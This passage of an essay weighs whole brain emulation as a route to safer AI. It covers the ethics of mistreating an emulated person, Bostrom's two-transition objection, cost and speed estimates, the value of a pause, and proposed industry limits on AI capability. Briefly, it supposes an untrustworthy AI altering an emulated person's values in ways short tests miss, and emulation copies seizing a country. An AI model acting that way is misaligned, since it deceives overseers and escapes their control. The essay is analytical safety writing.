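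The company might plead self-defence, but it created the danger. It might instead try to offset the mistreatment by giving Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. Pleasure for a later copy also cannot compensate an earlier one that the company deleted. A third defence is that a rival would get there first if the company took the time to treat Emma well. Every company in the race could say the same, so this is a better argument for common rules than for mistreating Emma.

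Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such a being, and that developers should wait until they have dealt with these problems. They do not think aligning one ethically is impossible.

Consent might remove some of the difficulty. A volunteer could agree before the scan to monitoring, surprise tests and daily resets, whereas nobody can ask an AI model for consent before it exists. But the copy might change its mind, and if a company edited the copy to remove its objection, the consent would be worthless. Early, faulty versions might be unable to consent at all. Emma's mental states, for example, resemble dreaming or psychosis when she first begins to function.

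Animals cannot consent either, and teams will probably run many emulated mice before they try a human. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. Under this rule, a laboratory that may not inflict severe pain on a living mouse should not do the equivalent to an emulated one, even though nobody knows whether the emulated mouse feels anything.

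Mistreatment could also make a human emulation less safe. The case for trusting one rests on its human feelings, which include resentment. Someone who discovered that her friends were actors and her escape was staged might well stop caring about the people who arranged it.

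## Whether emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer

Even a trustworthy emulation would not remove the danger from AI, because people could still build more powerful AI from scratch. Many supporters of emulation therefore see it as a way to prepare. They hope that emulated researchers, who would think much faster than ordinary ones, could solve the safety problems before anyone builds that AI.

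### A faster team of safety researchers

Salamon set out the proposal in a talk based on joint work with Shulman. They regard the present situation as unstable and expect it to end in one of four lasting states: human extinction, totalitarianism, or a rapid rise of superintelligent AI that people either control or fail to control. A world with emulations would be unstable too. If human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so such a world would lead to AI unless somebody permanently stopped the research. Salamon still thinks a period with emulations would probably make a good ending more likely.

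Emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer mainly by giving the leader in an AI race more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If the leader had a similar lead and reached emulation first, emulations that think 100 times faster than people would have 400 subjective years to work on safety, and emulations that think 1,000 times faster would have 4,000. Emulations would also speed up whenever computers did, so the AI programs they were experimenting with would never seem to them to get faster. And because people already know what humans are like, they could prepare many of the safeguards for emulations in advance.

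Eth adds that society could upload unusually intelligent and ethical people. Hanson expects most emulated workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and perhaps better at coordinating. Eth argues that if such a team couldn't build safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. That follows only if both teams work under the same conditions, and Eth concedes that they might not. Hanson's emulations live in a fiercely competitive economy, where firms might treat safeguards as optional.

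Some supporters also expect emulations to make AI safer by changing government and the economy. Emulated people would want governments to police large computers, since a criminal could hold them captive on one, and that policing would make it harder to run dangerous AI in secret. Companies would also have less need for AI because so much emulated labour would be available. But an economy full of emulations would grow quickly and build many more chips, which AI developers could use too.

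### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom's main objection in *Superintelligence* is that powerful AI will still arrive even if emulation comes first. The brain's design limits what an emulation can become, while AI built from scratch has no such limit and will eventually be stronger. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive two dangerous changes, the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of that AI. If AI comes first and goes well, it can help manage the arrival of emulations, so humanity has only one dangerous change to survive.

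Some notation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let a be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in disaster, b the chance that the later arrival of AI does, and c the chance that AI's arrival ends in disaster if it comes first. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − a)(1 − b) > 1 − c.

The table uses an illustrative 5% for a.

| Risk if AI comes first (c) | Emulation first is safer if b is below | Cut in AI risk that emulations must achieve |
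|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | All of it |
| 20% | 15.8% | About a fifth |
| 50% | 47.4% | About a twentieth |

Bostrom's argument against developing emulations first is strongest for someone who is fairly confident that AI will go well, because emulations would have little risk left to remove. For a pessimist about AI, even a modest reduction in risk could justify developing emulations first, but a pessimist may also doubt that people would handle emulations well. If emulations carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and AI without them carries a 50% risk, emulations have to cut the AI risk by at least a quarter to avoid raising the overall risk.

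*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists several reasons why AI might be less risky if it arrives after emulations than if it arrives without them (b lower than c). The transition to AI should be less abrupt, because the world would already contain many fast minds. Emulations might also find the new AI easier to control than biological humans would, because they would be closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation might extend its lead and develop AI with little interference from rivals. Bostrom still finds the overall effect unclear. He thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humans can solve the control problem, who worry less about neuromorphic AI or about power being split among many groups, and who expect emulation and AI to arrive close enough together that promoting emulation could change which comes first.

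Mineault and colleagues point out that emulation is worth pursuing if it is safer than the other routes to general AI, even if it is not completely safe. The size of any advantage is hard to judge, however. Eth expects the first emulations to be fairly harmless, but Shulman describes how competition could make groups of copied emulations dangerous.

Both estimates depend on how many emulations there are and how fast they run. Millions of fast copies could do a great deal of safety research and could also take over a country. A few dozen slow ones could do neither, which would lower *a* but leave *b* close to *c*.

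### What an emulated researcher would cost

A 2026 cost calculation suggests that the first emulations would be few and slow. It assumes a brain with 86 billion neurons, each with five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses, each following the Tsodyks–Markram model. The program would update everything 10,000 times a second and run on H100s, a widely used type of AI chip.

- **Arithmetic.** Each synapse needs about eight operations per update, or 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in all. A chip does about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind a second, so the job takes some 209,000 chips.
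- **Reading from memory.** With 16 bytes per synapse, the program has to read 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. A chip can read about 3 × 10¹², so this takes nine million chips.
- **Skipping idle synapses.** Neurons in the cortex spike only one to five times a second on average, so nearly all of those updates find that nothing has happened. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it avoids most of the arithmetic and the reading.
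- **Storage.** The program still has to keep every synapse in memory, including the idle ones, and this now determines how many chips it needs.

By this calculation, an emulation needs about 20,000 chips. Schons arrives at a similar number, but for the simplest neurons. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run. If it thinks five times as fast as a person, the work a person would do in an hour costs $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled professional.

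The storage step is more optimistic than it looks because it depends on engineers compressing the model, mainly by deleting its weakest synapses. Uncompressed, a model with working plasticity needs roughly 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, and even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and cost $75,000 an hour. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such compression. The risk is greater for an emulation of a specific person than for a generic one, because some of the person's memories may depend on weak synapses.

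By one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run 20 emulations, at 20,000 chips each. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy.

As computing gets cheaper, the cost of running a human emulation may fall to the level of human wages before the first one exists. Cheaper computing is less likely to close the cost gap with AI, because it makes AI cheaper too. The brain also evolved under tight physical constraints, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, so an AI designed for research should need less computing than an emulation to get the same result.

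Engineers might reduce the computation required by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Carlsmith (2020) estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what the brain does, hundreds of times fewer than the detailed model needs even after skipping idle synapses. The network could probably learn to imitate a person's next few seconds, but to learn how that person's beliefs change over a year, it might need examples from emulations that had lived through a year. It would also imitate only the person's behavior, without the inner workings that were the reason for trusting the emulation.

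### Why a thousandfold speed-up is unlikely at first

Salamon's figure of 4,000 years depends on a speed-up like the thousandfold increase Hanson expects. The obstacle to such a speed-up is keeping thousands of chips synchronized.

Each update covers 100 microseconds of brain time. At N times human speed, the chips have 100/N microseconds to finish an update and exchange spikes. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs around 11 microseconds per update for the arithmetic.

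| Speed | Time per update | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 20 microseconds | About 9 microseconds left for synapses and communication |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | Too short even for the arithmetic |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | About as long as one message and reply between chips |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | Light travels only 30 metres |

More chips would speed up the arithmetic, at a higher cost, but would not make messages travel faster. The communication limit is probably looser than the table implies. A spike often takes a millisecond or more to reach a distant neuron, so chips that hold distant parts of the brain could exchange spikes every ten updates or so. That might allow 100 times human speed on expensive custom hardware, but a thousandfold speed-up would still leave only about a microsecond for each exchange.

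Existing simulations are far from either figure. Fudan University's human-sized model runs at 1/120 of real-time speed, so it would have to become 600 times faster to reach five times human speed.

At that speed, a four-year lead gives each emulation 20 years instead of 4,000. Fifty emulations running throughout would live a total of 1,000 years and cost about $70 billion. The same money would pay for about 175,000 years of human work at $200 an hour. Emulations would still have an advantage on problems that one mind has to think through in sequence, since hiring more people doesn't make anyone think faster. A fivefold speedup is useful, but it is a much weaker reason than a thousandfold one to accept a second dangerous transition.

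### Why the plan needs a pause

General AI will probably exist before the first human emulation. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that emulations, if ever created, would probably come in the distant future or after general AI. If AI development continued at full speed, AI systems would be much more capable by the time an emulated researcher could help, and they could do most safety research more cheaply than emulations could.

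The Foresight Institute says the strategy can work only if general AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can make emulation arrive much sooner, and that effort does not create other dangers. Governments or companies could meet the first condition by halting AI development at some level. They would then use existing AI to speed up brain research, build emulations, have the emulations work on safety, and then resume AI development. Salamon mentions a similar order, in which a partly controlled AI helps build emulations, which then help build more advanced AI.

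One difficulty with this plan is that people who trust an AI to build a human mind could perhaps trust it to do the safety research directly. Brain models may be easier to check than safety research, because researchers can compare an emulated mouse with a real one but can't easily test a theory of how to control superintelligence. But an untrustworthy AI could alter the emulated person's values in ways that short tests would miss. The plan works best when people can trust the AI with narrow, checkable steps but not with open-ended research.

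### How much a head start is worth

If emulations matter only during a pause, then the value of funding them now depends on whether the pause would last long enough. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build once it begins. The chance that it lasts long enough is e^(−hT). If earlier research brings emulations forward by D months, where D is small compared with T, this chance rises by about

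hD × e^(−hT).

The gain is small if h is very high, because the pause collapses before emulations arrive on either schedule. It is also small if h is very low, because the pause lasts until they arrive on either schedule. It is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals D/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718.

The sceptics who made this calculation take T as 12 months and estimate that $100 million spent before general AI would save about 0.3 months. This spending could then add at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%. They use 0.3% as a more typical figure, since h is unlikely to have exactly the best value. They multiply this by a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and the world would agree on a pause, and by a 10% reduction in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrived in time, which gives three in a million.

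The last two numbers are little more than guesses, but the formula itself also rests on assumptions that could fail.

The risk of collapse may not be constant. Whatever its pattern, the gain is roughly D times the chance of collapse per month around month T. If a treaty were certain to collapse between months 10 and 14, and equally likely to do so at any time in that window, that chance would be 25% a month, and saving 0.3 months would add 7.5 percentage points. But a funder would need luck for month T to fall in such a window.

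Emulations would need time to produce useful research. If that took another 12 months, the pause would have to last 24 months, and the maximum gain would fall to about 0.5%.

**AI may not be available to help.** The calculation assumes that AI does nearly all the research during the pause, so earlier work saves little time. A stricter pause might forbid AI capable of this. If emulation then took 20 years and earlier work saved two, the maximum gain would be 24 ÷ (2.718 × 240) ≈ 3.7%. Early funding is most valuable in this case, but the pause would have to last for decades.

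Visible progress towards emulations could persuade governments to extend the pause a little. It could also reveal new ways to build brain-like AI and tempt somebody to break the agreement.

By the same estimates, small grants save more time per dollar. The first $10 million would save about 0.15 months, $100 million about 0.3 months, and $1 billion 0.5 months.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

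AI companies have begun to discuss limits on their own progress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to AI's intelligence and put safeguards in place before each increase.

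According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests each model before the later stages of training on private code kept out of the training data. The score is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. Companies would not cross the first limit until their methods for monitoring AI had reached a specified milestone. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September.

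Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company uses its own code for the test, so the scores are not comparable. He also warned that if companies limit only the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, both score about 0.904, so a limit on the score would have treated them the same, although Anthropic's capability index rates them at 127 and 142.5. In his post, Kaplan also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which The Rupture Brief did not find in either of OpenAI's essays.

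These proposals make some kind of pause easier to imagine than it was when the sceptics gave their 1% estimate, though that estimate also covers the chance that emulations would be useful. None of the proposals is designed to give emulation time to catch up. A company could pass a limit as soon as its monitoring was good enough, perhaps within months. AISI has found that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, so a company that followed this rule strictly might wait longer than it expected. But a longer wait would let a rival gain more by breaking the agreement, and without independent checks other companies might not notice.

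### Gains short of a full emulation

Some proposed benefits don't require a team of fast emulated researchers. Participants at the Foresight Institute's workshop discussed using emulation technology to supervise AI systems and give feedback for training them. Eth hoped that fast emulations would give AI much more human feedback to learn human values from. Both ideas depend on price, because emulations at $8,000 an hour would be a poor source of feedback when living people will answer the same questions for far less.

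Eth also suggests connecting an AI directly to a human brain, which would supply the wishes for the AI to carry out. An emulated brain would be much easier to connect than a living one, and a fast emulation would slow the AI down less. Cost matters less here because only one or a few emulations would be needed, but the arrangement would depend heavily on whose brain is emulated and how faithful the copy is.

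Researchers could also study a single emulation to learn how human values work. Sceptics reply that language models already contain detailed information about what people value, and that researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. Both sources can show what people value, but they reveal less about the mechanism that makes a person act on those values when doing so requires sacrifice, which is the part that alignment researchers would most like to reproduce. One emulated person might be unrepresentative, however, and scanning many people would multiply the cost.

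Much of this knowledge could come earlier, from work on the drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. An emulated mouse would be especially useful. Researchers can already switch groups of neurons on and off in living mice, but they can't return a mouse to an earlier state and repeat the experiment. With an emulation, they could repeat an encounter between a mother and her pups a thousand times, change one group of neurons each time, and see which changes made her stop caring for the pups.

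A workshop cited by Mineault and colleagues rated emulation as potentially the most valuable way for neuroscience to help AI safety, but also the least feasible. Smaller projects on animal drives lack most of that potential value, but they could produce results without a pause in AI development or a complete emulation of a human brain.
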